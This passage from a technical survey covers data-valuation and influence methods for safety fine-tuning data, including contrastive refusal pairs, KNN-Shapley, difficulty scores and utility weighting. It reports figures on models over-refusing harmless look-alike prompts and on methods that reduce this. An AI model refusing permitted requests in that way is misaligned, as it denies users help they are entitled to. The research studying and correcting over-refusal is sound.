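Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that, even in ordinary linear regression, ranking training examples by influence can fail to find the $k$ examples whose removal would change a prediction the most. Their exact formula for removing two examples lets us check the sum of the individual scores for a contrastive pair. The formula uses each example's leverage, which is how strongly its label affects the model's prediction for that same example, and the cross-leverage, which is how strongly one example's label affects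 the prediction for the other.

Suppose each example has a leverage of 0.4 and the cross-leverage is 0.3. In a contrastive pair, the model's errors on the two examples are equal and opposite. In a redundant pair, they are the same. Taking the true effect of removing both examples as 1, the formula gives:

| Pair | Sum of influence scores | Sum of exact leave-one-out effects | True effect of removing both |
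|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Redundant | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

The influence scores of a contrastive pair add up to nearly the pair's joint effect here, and the match improves as the two inputs become more alike. The exact leave-one-out effects add up to too much, as in Example A. For redundant pairs, both sums are much too small. So in linear regression, the bigger problem for contrastive pairs is the ranking, because the two members' individual effects on a prediction have opposite signs and can each be far larger than their joint effect.

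Hu and colleagues call the redundant case amplification. If four identical examples each have a leverage of 0.2, removing all four has 16 times the effect of removing one, whereas adding their individual effects would give only four times. They also describe cancellation, where removing the two examples with the largest individual effects does less than removing one of them.

An adaptive method partly addresses this by repeatedly removing the most influential example, refitting the model, and rescoring the remaining examples. It did better than a single ranking in all three of Hu and colleagues' tests on real data, which used a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network. But it can't recover from a bad first choice, and the first choice can be wrong when the data contains clusters of copies.

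Rescoring would also help in the two-feature example. After enough training on refused members, the model would tend to refuse, and the permitted members would move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. But each rescoring requires computing a new set of gradients, which removes much of the reason for using one score per example.

### Refusal gradients in language models

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured gradients on real refusals in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They computed the gradient for each of 200 harmful requests paired with refusals, then found the ten directions that best summarised those gradients. On three chat models, these directions accounted for 82% to 89% of the squared length of the average gradient from another 200 harmful requests. Refusals of very different requests therefore push a model's parameters in much the same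 few directions.

Gradients from refusals overlap partly because refusals use similar words. Chen and colleagues tested this by pairing ordinary harmless requests with the same refusals. For Llama 2 7B, the top ten directions held 0.78 of the gradient energy for harmful requests with refusals, 0.57 for harmless requests with refusals, and 0.29 for harmless requests with helpful answers. The repeated wording explains much of the overlap, but not all of it. This fits Kim and Kim's finding that stock refusals add to over-refusal.

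They then tested how these shared directions affect 200 harmless look-alikes. For each one, they compared the gradient for refusing with the gradient for giving the correct, helpful answer. The average gradient on the harmful data aligned more closely with the gradient for refusing. For 70% to 84% of the look-alikes, depending on the model and stage of training, the effect within the ten directions was strong enough that a small training step on the harmful data should make refusal more likely relative to the helpful answer.

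But the first-order prediction was a weak guide to individual prompts. When Chen and colleagues took one such step, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.37. Koh and colleagues found a far higher correlation for logistic regression, though they studied large groups rather than single prompts.

Their training method, GOAL, removes the ten directions from the gradients of harmless look-alikes and leaves the other gradients unchanged. It also adds a contrastive loss similar to Lu and colleagues', but during safety training rather than before it. The training data contained 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes with helpful answers.

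Judging by the two-feature example, the first part of GOAL would backfire. In that example, the permitted member's push on the shared wording is useful because it cancels the refused member's push. Removing the refused member's direction from the permitted gradient would shrink the permitted member's push from 0.5 to about 0.01, and the model would learn to refuse both requests.

Language models behave differently, probably because a refusal and an answer are two long texts rather than two values of one output. Training towards either text can move some parameters the same way. Chen and colleagues found that for 70% to 76% of look-alikes, the part of the gradient that GOAL removes would have raised the probability of a refusal more than that of the helpful answer. So we shouldn't assume that gradients cancel inside a chatbot as cleanly as they do in the two-feature example. PCGrad, an older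 method that intervenes only when gradients oppose each other, also reduced over-refusal less than removing the ten directions did.

The table gives the share of harmless look-alikes in OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult part of OR-Bench, that each model answered.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Directions removed | Contrastive loss only | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% | 64.0% | 70.1% |
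| Llama 2 7B | 26.5% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 69.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% | 73.0% |

GOAL beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so changing the gradients does add something. Safety on JailbreakBench stayed the same as before training or improved. For both Llama models, however, the largest gain came from ordinary fine-tuning on data that included the 100 look-alikes. Some of the look-alikes came from OR-Bench-Hard, but GOAL also beat ordinary fine-tuning on two benchmarks that supplied no training data.

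Chen and colleagues also tried giving harmful examples less weight, the kind of adjustment a per-example score might suggest. Reweighting changes the length of an example's gradient but can't change its direction. Halving the harmful examples' weight for Llama 2 7B raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered from 66.0% to 68.6%, but lowered the JailbreakBench safety score from 96% to 86%.

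### Changing the weight or changing the response

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this difference more directly in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They mainly studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 such questions and selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples. Then they retrained four open models with one of these sets deleted, doubled in weight, or rewritten. To rewrite an example, they kept the request but replaced the response with either a statement that the model couldn't answer or one that encouraged answering.

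Influence scores didn't reliably predict the effects of retraining. According to the scores, deleting the top examples should make a model abstain less, and doubling their weight should make it abstain more. But the effects varied between models and stages of training, were sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted, and were no better than those of choosing examples at random. Changing the weight by other amounts didn't help.

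Rewriting worked much better. OLMo 2 7B originally abstained on 46.9% of the unanswerable questions. Replacing training responses with abstentions raised this to 50.2% when the examples were chosen at random, 59.7% when they were the top-scoring ones, and 63.3% when they were the bottom-scoring ones. The influence scores identified examples that mattered for the behaviour, even though they were poor at predicting the effect of removing them.

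Logistic regression may explain why rewriting an example has a much stronger effect than deleting it. Suppose a model gives a permitted request a 10% chance of refusal. The example's gradient is $0.1x$, so deleting it removes only that much. Changing its label to "refuse" makes the gradient $-0.9x$, which is ten times as large a change as deletion. Redundancy probably weakens deletion further, since many of the remaining 62,400 examples could train the same behavior.

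Examples from both ends of the ranking also looked more like unanswerable questions to the model than the training data did on average. One of the top examples asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines. One of the bottom examples asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response answers anyway. The questions are similar in kind and get opposite responses, though they aren't a contrastive pair. Top-k selection would keep only examples like the first. When Luo and colleagues selected examples for rewriting by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, the effects were also among the largest.

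They used their smallest model to compare several ways of choosing which examples to rewrite. Influence functions with curvature had the largest lasting effect. Most of the alternatives, including the plain dot product of gradients and its length-adjusted version, had effects much closer to those of random selection. This is some support for including curvature, although the comparison tested ways of finding examples to rewrite, not ways of choosing a training set.

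The last experiment tested safety refusals instead of abstention. The target set was 300 harmful prompts, with no harmless ones to penalise over-refusal. Rewriting the top-scoring examples as refusals raised OLMo 2 7B's score on harmful jailbreak prompts from 0.792 to 0.880, while its XSTest score fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting random examples left both scores almost unchanged. Luo and colleagues interpret the fall on XSTest as over-refusal and suggest that the target set was too broad.

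Over-refusal is a likely explanation, because they had just added 1,600 refusals without any permitted counterparts. But the XSTest score also fell to 0.252 when they rewrote the same examples to encourage compliance, which should have reduced over-refusal. The score must therefore reflect something besides refusals of harmless prompts, so the drop from 0.516 to 0.252 doesn't measure how much over-refusal increased.

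## Why can a boundary example look mislabelled or too hard?

People often clean a dataset by correcting or deleting examples that have low data values and seem mislabelled. The benchmark *OpenDataVal* (2023) tests for this use by splitting examples into two clusters by value and predicting that those in the lower cluster are mislabelled. Others use difficulty scores to find bad labels, or to keep hard examples out of early training.

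A correct example near a boundary can fail all of these checks. The examples around it have the other response and the model keeps getting it wrong, as also happens with a mislabelled example.

### Disagreement with the neighbours

KNN-Shapley shows the problem exactly. It computes Shapley values for a K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by looking at the K closest training examples. For one test input, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, define utility as the number of those K neighbours with the correct label, divided by K. They sort the $N$ training examples from nearest to farthest and work inwards from the farthest:

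$$s_N = \frac{m_N}{N}, \qquad s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{\max(K,i)}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the same label as the test input and 0 if it doesn't. The value changes only where the label changes from one example to the next. With $K=1$, the divisor is $i$. Example $i$ can decide the answer only when a random subset contains none of the $i-1$ closer examples, which has probability $1/i$ if all subset sizes are equally likely.

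Suppose the data contain one permitted member and three refusals, and a harmful test prompt lies closest to the permitted member. The farthest refusal gets 1/4, and the other two get the same score because they share its label. The permitted member has the wrong label for this prompt, so it gets $1/4 - 1 = -0.75$. For a harmless test prompt with the same order of neighbours, the three refusals get 0 and the permitted member gets 1.

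| Training example, nearest first | Harmful test prompt | Harmless test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted member | −0.75 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0.25 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.25 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 1 |

The final score is an average over the test prompts. If a share $p$ of them is harmless, the permitted member scores $p - 0.75(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. With more refusals, this threshold rises towards one half.

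If a harmful request wrongly paired with an answer took the permitted member's place, it would also get −0.75 from the harmful test prompt. Only a harmless test prompt could distinguish the two examples, since one should be close to the permitted member but not to the mislabelled request. If the test has no such prompts, a developer who deletes examples with negative scores will delete both.

The permitted member scores higher when the refused member is also in the data. If the refused member replaces one of the three refusals and lies even closer to the harmful test prompt than the permitted member does, the classifier gets that prompt right. The permitted member's score on that prompt then rises from −0.75 to −0.25, and its average score is positive once a fifth of the test prompts are harmless.

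*A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) changes the utility function so that an empty training set counts as a random guess instead of a certain failure. This version detected wrong labels better on most datasets, but it is slightly less favourable to the permitted member in the original example. The two scores become −0.875 and 0.875, so more than half of the test prompts must be harmless for the member's average score to be positive.

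Some tools don't use a separate test set. Cleanlab's *data_valuation* module, part of a data-cleaning library, takes only the training examples and their labels, so the training examples also have to serve as the test. It describes scores below 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) as a sign that an example harms the model. In a dataset made up entirely of tight contrastive pairs, each example's nearest neighbour would be its partner, which has the other label. A one-neighbour classifier would then get every example wrong, and the Shapley values, which add up to the total utility, would sum to zero. How close this comes to happening depends on the features. An embedding that captures harm well would place the two halves of a pair further apart than one that mostly captures wording.

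### Low value and wrong label are different things

In experiments with artificially flipped labels, low values identify errors well. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, flipped 10% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and KNN-Shapley found the errors faster than the other methods tested. But an example with a randomly flipped label usually sits among examples that clearly belong to a different class from the one it was given. Such experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a score can distinguish a mislabelled example from a correctly labelled one that has neighbours of the other class.

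Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative experiment in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, where they call disagreement with neighbours the strongest signal of a wrong label. After flipping 5% of the labels, they tested how well different scores found the flipped labels, and how well they found low-value examples whose correction would improve the classifier. KNN-Shapley, as Jia and colleagues introduced it, was among the best at finding flipped labels. Yet changing the labels of the first few examples it picked often left accuracy unchanged, because a wrong label surrounded by correct ones rarely decides a prediction. Scores that count only changes in the classifier's final decision picked examples whose relabelling raised accuracy significantly, but those weren't necessarily the flipped ones. Some may have been correct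 boundary examples that lay near test inputs of the other class, though Zhang and colleagues don't check this.

In *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) valued 10,000 training texts from SST-2, a sentiment classification dataset. Deleting the 1,452 texts with negative KNN-Shapley values raised a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%. Deleting another 4,548 with small positive values raised it to 89.8%. They conclude that zero is too lenient a cut-off, which they attribute to the contributions examples make to very small subsets. It is hard to believe that 6,000 of the 10,000 labels were wrong, so many of the deleted texts were probably correctly labelled but unhelpful to this classifier on this test.

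The (16, 1) setting of Beta Shapley, the best detector of flipped labels that Kwon and Zou tested, may be a bad weighting for pairs because it gives each half only 6% of the pair's joint value.

Averaging an example's values over the test set hides part of the difference between boundary examples and mislabelled ones. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem when trying to remove watermarks, which are odd training examples that a model's owner plants to prove ownership. Watermarks and ordinary images both had low values on some test images, and their averages overlapped. Ranking examples by their highest value on any test image worked better than all the other methods. This ranking should also help with contrastive pairs if the test set includes both sides. In the worked example, the permitted member's highest value is 1, whereas a mislabelled request with no harmless prompts nearby would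 never get far above zero.

### What difficulty scores measure

Difficulty scores measure how well the model fits each example's own label during training, without using the example's neighbours or the test set. The simplest is the loss, $-\ln c$, where $c$ is the probability the model gives to the label. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) introduces EL2N, which is the length of the error vector (the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones) a few passes into training, averaged over several networks. With two possible responses and a single network, EL2N equals $\sqrt{2}\,(1-c)$.

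Suppose a model trained mostly on refusals assigns a 90% probability to refusing each of two requests. One is the harmless question about killing a Python process, correctly labelled "answer". The other is a harmful request that somebody mislabelled "answer". In both cases $c = 0.1$, so both have a loss of 2.30 and an EL2N score of 1.27, and no cut-off on either score can separate them.

Paul and colleagues derive EL2N as an approximation to the length of an example's gradient, which limits how much the example can change the model's loss on any other example in one training step. They note that an example with a high score may still contribute little, because gradients can cancel. In a contrastive pair, most of the cancelling is useful, but a score based on length can't show that.

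A forgetting count is the number of times an example goes from correctly to incorrectly classified during training. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, treat examples that the model never learns as forgotten infinitely often. The members of a contrastive pair can be forgotten many times. In the two-feature logistic regression from earlier, one update on the refused member makes the model refuse both requests, and the next update, on the permitted member, makes it answer both. If the updates keep alternating at the same step size, the model switches back and forth for more than 40 updates, until the weight on the distinguishing detail is large enough for it to get both right.

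Mislabelled examples also get high forgetting counts. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the changed examples were the most forgotten, and the model forgot every one of them at least once. In the original data, the most forgotten images were correctly labelled but unusual, such as a truck against a brown background.

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) scores each example with two numbers, which gives it a better chance of telling the cases apart. It records the probability a model gives an example's label after each pass over the data. The mean of those probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. Examples with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous".

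| Score | Correct boundary example | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | High until the model learns the distinction | High until the model memorises the label |
| EL2N | High | High, often among the highest |
| Forgetting count | High while the two sides compete | High, or infinite if never learned |
| Confidence and variability | Often high variability, but steadily low confidence if the data lack similar examples | Usually low confidence, sometimes with higher variability |

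The boundary column is partly a prediction, since none of these experiments used deliberately written pairs. An example's score may also depend on the surrounding data. A permitted request with many similar ones in the data would tend to be ambiguous, while a single permitted request among hundreds of refusals could stay at low confidence throughout training, as a mislabelled example would.

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect wrong labels from confidence alone. It was perfect on labels they had flipped themselves, but they had flipped only easy examples, so the test didn't show whether it could tell mislabelled examples from hard ones with correct labels. They also applied it to the original data and relabelled a sample by hand. In WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning dataset, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with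 13% of the rest. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. The classifier is therefore useful for choosing which examples to check, but deleting every flagged example would also remove many correct ones.

### Filters that avoid hard examples

An easy-first curriculum trains on easy examples before hard ones. Self-paced learning, a version from 2010, counts an example as easy if its loss is below a limit, and raises that limit as training goes on. A low-loss filter keeps the limit fixed and never trains on the examples above it.

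Either method can split a contrastive pair, because the member that matches the model's existing behaviour has the lower loss. For example, the two-feature model that leans towards answering has a 38% chance of refusing each request. Its loss is 0.47 on the permitted member and 0.97 on the refused member, so a limit of 0.6 admits only the permitted member. One training step on that member raises the refused member's loss to 1.22. A curriculum eventually raises the limit enough to admit the refused member, but a fixed filter excludes it permanently. If the model leaned towards refusing, the same filter would exclude the permitted member.

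Filtering by confidence has a similar effect on real images. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) examines FixMatch, which trains a model on its own predictions for unlabelled images and rejects images whose predictions have low confidence. Halfway through training on CIFAR-100 with 200 labelled images, the rejected images were markedly biased towards class boundaries.

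The closest test for language models is in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), which argues for filtering difficult examples out of preference data (pairs of responses with a label for the better one). Training on the hardest examples made models worse. To check whether wrong labels were the cause, the researchers flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, and the models did no better. They conclude that label noise isn't the main cause. The result makes it unlikely that most of those labels were wrong, but flipping a whole group helps only if more than half of its labels are wrong. If a third had been wrong, the flip would have corrected that third and made the other two thirds wrong.

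The result is also an argument against keeping every hard example, because correct examples can harm a model that isn't able to learn from them. But it doesn't show that a developer should drop hard permitted requests from safety data, since the experiment didn't separate boundary examples from other difficult ones.

### Filters that seek out hard examples

The opposite policy, keeping the hardest examples, can overvalue both boundary examples and errors. It works fairly well on clean data. Paul and colleagues trained on the half of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores and lost no accuracy. But leaving out a small group with the very highest scores improved the results, and leaving them out helped more when some labels were wrong. When they kept only a small fraction of the data, accuracy dropped sharply, probably because the hardest examples covered too little of what was in the test set.

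Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, put wrong labels on 30% of the training examples in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset. Keeping the examples with the highest EL2N scores or forgetting counts then worked very badly, because most of those examples were mislabelled. Reversing the ranking to remove the hardest examples first fixed most of the damage. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reversed EL2N did about as well as a method that used information about which labels were wrong.

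Developers need opposite policies for the same score depending on how many labels are wrong, and the score doesn't show how many are. Reversing the score would also remove correct boundary examples early. That may be worthwhile when 30% of the labels are wrong, but probably isn't when 1% are.

Even with clean labels, Freese and Theunissen found that random selection beat both scores when they kept very few examples. Swayamdipta and colleagues saw a similar failure on WinoGrande when they kept fewer examples. Training on the most ambiguous third gave 87.6% accuracy on a separate test, compared with 86.0% for the full data and 85.6% for a random third, but a model trained on the most ambiguous 17% did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of that smaller subset with easy examples made training work again. The value of a hard example therefore depends on whether the training set also includes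 easier ones, which can't be measured by scoring the hard example alone.

Test sets have the same problem when their makers keep only the examples that models fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured it using two human relabellings of ImageNet's validation images. The original labels were wrong for about 11% of all the images, 28% of those that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% of the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong. These figures imply that keeping only those 1,892 images would retain roughly 21% of the mislabelled images but under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the 1,892 were correctly labelled images of a single object, which is the kind of example such a filter is meant to find.

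### Telling a boundary example from a wrong label

Tracking an example during training helps a little in telling whether it is mislabelled or just hard. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracks the uncertainty of a model's predictions as it trains on medical images. The uncertainty fell steadily for correctly labelled images and stayed high for mislabelled ones. However, it could also stay high for correctly labelled ones that were hard to learn, so uncertainty alone wasn't a reliable test.

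Learnability compares the model with a second one, usually called the reference model:

$$\text{learnability}(i) = \ell_i(\text{current model}) - \ell_i(\text{reference model})$$

A reference model that has learned the task from trustworthy data should assign a high probability to the correct label of a boundary example and a low probability to a wrong label. In the table below, the current model assigns a 10% probability to each of the first two examples' labels, while the reference model assigns 90% to the correct label and 5% to the wrong one.

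| Example | Current loss | Reference loss | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless look-alike, correctly labelled "answer" | 2.30 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| Harmful request, mislabelled "answer" | 2.30 | 3.00 | −0.69 |
| Clear refusal that both models have learned | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Loss and EL2N couldn't separate the first two rows, but learnability does so easily. However, the reference model has to place the boundary correctly. If it over-refuses too, giving the harmless request the same 10% chance of an answer, the look-alike's learnability falls to zero. A reference model trained on the same mislabelled data may have memorised the wrong label, which would make that label appear learnable.

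Selecting by learnability can also split pairs. Before safety training, a chatbot already answers the permitted request in a pair, so only the request it should refuse has high learnability. As with gradient scores, top-k selection would then keep only refusals unless the developer recomputed the scores during training. Some methods use learnability to choose the examples in a batch jointly.

Human judgement can supply information that the model doesn't have. People should agree that a chatbot may explain how to kill a Python process, even if the model is unsure. If most people agree with the label but the model has low confidence in it, the example is probably correct and the model hasn't learned it. If most people agree on a different label, the original is probably an error. If people are split, neither response may be clearly right. Such cases are common among hard examples. In the part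 of SNLI where several people labelled each example, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that low model confidence often went with disagreement between annotators.

Having people check labels costs money, but they need to check only the doubtful examples. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) argues that discarding boundary examples is generally a mistake and proposes sending them to experts, although its analysis assumes that the experts are always right. ImageNet-A, a test set of images that a standard classifier got wrong, suggests that a human check can work. After the images had been filtered with the classifier, people selected clear ones of single objects. Guo estimates that only 10% of the test set's labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

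The source of the labels may matter most for harmless requests. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares two ways of labelling 443 pairs in safety preference data. On average, the models refused 40.5% of benign prompts with one set of labels and 45.6% with the other, but they refused about 85% of toxic prompts with both. So a disagreement between labellers could change how often a model refuses harmless requests without affecting its results on a test that uses only harmful prompts.

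The most direct evidence that an example is contrastive is its counterpart. If a developer records which requests were written as a pair, and a person has confirmed both responses, the two labels are expected to differ, and the difference shouldn't count against either. A cleaning tool could exempt such pairs from deletion, or flag both halves to be reviewed together.

Finding a close neighbour with the other label doesn't by itself prove that the two examples form a contrastive pair. A nearest-neighbour search can't distinguish such a pair from two paraphrases of the same harmful request, one refused and one answered by mistake. Someone has to confirm that the difference in wording changes what the model should do.

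## How does the choice of test decide what a pair is worth?

A contrastive pair can have two correct labels and still be worth nothing, because an example's value also depends on which prompts are in the test and how much each kind of mistake counts. In safety training, it depends mainly on how a developer weighs harmful prompts against harmless ones.

### Weighing refusals against answers

Take a utility function with an explicit weight $w$, between 0 and 1, on the harmful side:

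$$U = w \times (\text{harmful prompts refused}) + (1-w) \times (\text{harmless prompts answered})$$

Both quantities are percentages. The table below uses invented numbers that are slightly more realistic than the idealised ones for the Python pair. After training on the refused member alone, the model still answers some look-alikes, and adding the permitted member removes some correct refusals.

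| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100% |
| Refused member only | 95% | 30% |
| Permitted member only | 10% | 100% |
| Both | 85% | 80% |

Adding the permitted member to the empty set changes nothing. Adding it to the refused member lowers refusals of harmful prompts by 10 points and raises answers to harmless ones by 50, so utility changes by $50(1-w) - 10w$. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, $25 - 30w$. The same calculation gives the refused member a Shapley value of $125w - 45$.

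| Weight on harmful prompts, $w$ | Permitted member | Refused member | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | −45 | −20 |
| 0.25 | 17.5 | −13.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 48.75 | 51.25 |
| 0.9 | −2 | 67.5 | 65.5 |
| 1 | −5 | 80 | 75 |

The permitted member's score changes sign at $w = 5/6$. At $w = 1$ only harmful prompts count, and the score of −5 is correct for that test, since removing the permitted member would raise refusals from 85% to 95%. At $w = 0$ the refused member gets −45, because the model already answers every harmless prompt before safety training. A different semivalue wouldn't move the permitted member's threshold. The permitted member adds nothing to the empty set, so every semivalue gives it some share of $50 - 60w$. (The 3/7 threshold for KNN-Shapley was the same effect with a different learner.)

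Developers can set $w$ without meaning to. If utility is plain accuracy over all the test prompts, $w$ is the share of those prompts that are harmful. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones, so $w$ is 0.44. In a test with 1,000 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, $w$ is 0.91, and the permitted member in this example would score below zero.

In experiments on real models, the sign changes at a similar weight. When Gupta and colleagues added harmless prompts to the hardest half of their jailbreaks, the 8B model's refusals of harmless look-alikes fell by 34.8 points, while the share of successful attacks rose by 3.0 points. If utility gives weight $w$ to resisting attacks and $1-w$ to answering harmless prompts, the added block is worth $34.8(1-w) - 3.0w$, which is positive when $w$ is below 0.92. The same calculation gives thresholds between 0.87 and 0.91 for the random half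 and for their smaller model, and 0.87 for López-Ávila and colleagues' held-out pairs. These blocks of harmless data therefore lose their value only if a point on the harmful side counts roughly seven to twelve times as much as a point on the harmless side. That weighting could be reasonable for requests about biological weapons, but probably not for requests for rude jokes.

### Which harmless prompts are in the test

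A test can include harmless prompts and still fail to measure what a pair teaches if none of those prompts is near the line. In the earlier example, a threshold learner had no training data between 0.3 and 0.9, and adding a pair near the line raised its accuracy by 10 points. The threshold was inside that gap both before and after the pair was added. If every test prompt were below 0.3 or above 0.9, the learner would classify them all correctly with or without the pair, so the pair's measured value would be zero.

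For example, the model that Xue and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning with Alpaca data refused most of JailbreakBench's harmless requests but no maths problems. If the harmless half of the test had been maths problems, no added training example could have improved the score on that half.

The kind of harmless prompt can also reverse a choice between two training sets. With harmless prompts mixed in, Gupta and colleagues' 8B model refused more harmless look-alikes after training on the hardest jailbreaks than on a random half. On plain harmless prompts the order was the other way round, with 14.3% refused after the hardest half and 16.7% after the random half. The hardest half also gave better protection against attacks, so a developer who tested with plain prompts would prefer it at every $w$. With the look-alikes, the random half is better unless $w$ is above 0.87. (For the 3B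 model, the random half did better on both kinds of harmless prompt.)

A test may also not measure what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues report scores on WildJailbreak's benign prompts, where higher is supposed to be better. The score rose whenever they rewrote training responses as refusals and fell whenever they rewrote them to encourage compliance. A measure of over-refusal should do the opposite. A developer who used that score as the harmless-prompt half of a utility function would probably reward refusals twice.

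### How much do rankings change with the metric?

Trying a different $w$ doesn't require new training runs because, as Tamine and colleagues note, semivalues are linear in the utility function. An example's score at any $w$ is $w$ times its score on the harmful side plus $1-w$ times its score on the harmless side. Those two scores are −5 and 25 for the permitted member, and 80 and −45 for the refused member. A developer who keeps both scores can plot each example as a point and see how the ranking changes with the weights. Tamine and colleagues use this plot to define a robustness measure, which is the average angle the weight direction must turn before a chosen number of swaps occur in the ranking.

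They give helpfulness and harmlessness in language models as a case where this matters. If the top $k$ examples change a lot with the weights, a developer whose priorities shift will have to select examples and train again. Their experiments, though, use small standard datasets. The most striking experiment compares the values of the same examples under accuracy and under the F1 score. The table gives Kendall correlations, which are 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

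| Dataset | Shapley | Beta Shapley (4, 1) | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.87 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

On the credit data, if we pick two examples at random, the two Shapley rankings disagree about which is more valuable nearly three quarters of the time. Banzhaf is much steadier on most datasets. Tamine and colleagues attribute this to subset size. On Titanic, an example's contributions to the two metrics agree best in medium-sized subsets, where Banzhaf puts most of its weight. On Breast they agree at every size, so all three semivalues do well. Banzhaf isn't steadier on Pol, and in the comparison of accuracy with recall described earlier, it was far less steady than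 Shapley on one dataset.

Steadiness is good when two metrics reasonably measure the same goal, as accuracy and F1 often do, but less clearly good when the goal changes. If a developer starts to care more about over-refusal, permitted members should move up the ranking. Tamine and colleagues tested weighted combinations of two metrics and again found Banzhaf the steadiest, but they combined metrics that tend to improve together, such as squared and absolute error. Refusing more harmful prompts often means answering fewer harmless ones, so rankings of safety data may change much more.

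### Is the choice of utility arbitrary?

Diehl and Wilson (2025) reach a harsher conclusion, which is the title of their paper, *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. A machine-learning task determines how to train on the full dataset, but a semivalue also needs a utility for every smaller subset, including those nobody would train a model on. For example, a linear regression with 100 variables has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records, so someone has to choose the utility of such a small subset. The OpenDataVal code ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default.

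In the invented case above, suppose we treat a single example as too little data to train on. The two members of the pair then become interchangeable, and each gets 37.5 points on a test of only harmful prompts, whereas the permitted member got −5 before. The effect is this large only because the dataset has just two examples.

The metric's scale is also a choice. Mean squared error and its square root rank models identically, but two examples can be complementary on one scale and redundant on the other. Suppose the squared error is 100 with neither example, 64 with either one alone and 30.25 with both. The first example added removes 36 and the second removes 33.75, so the two are redundant. On the square-root scale the errors are 10, 8 and 5.5, so the first removes 2, the second removes 2.5, and the two are complementary. A pair whose examples each add exactly nothing alone, as in the idealised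 Python table, remains complementary on any increasing scale.

Diehl and Wilson's last source of ambiguity is how to weigh the two kinds of mistake against each other, which is the choice of $w$ again. They show that someone who wants to favour a particular group of contributors can, with little extra effort, search through defensible utility functions for the one that favours that group most. In their experiment on a credit dataset, with the average contributor's payment set to 1 unit, changing only how the utility function treated small subsets could shift the median contributor's payment by about 5 units. When a filter removed the lowest-ranked tenth of the data, the choice of utility decided whether 2% to 5% of all examples stayed, which equals 20% to 50% of the number removed.

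A score can reasonably depend on the test, however, because a permitted member is worth more to a developer who wants to avoid over-refusal. Diehl and Wilson accept this dependence for leave-one-out, calling sensitivity to the metric and test set "intrinsic to the task and unavoidable". Leave-one-out also avoids the other two problems they raise, since it uses no small subsets and a change of scale never alters its ranking. Banzhaf rankings barely changed with the treatment of small subsets, but they were about as unstable as Shapley rankings under the other two choices.

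The charge of gaming is most serious when the scores determine contributors' pay. Agreeing on the utility function before computing the scores would remove much of the opportunity for gaming. A developer selecting data for their own model has nobody to favour, but they still have to choose $w$ and should check whether the selection changes at nearby values.

### What recent selectors score

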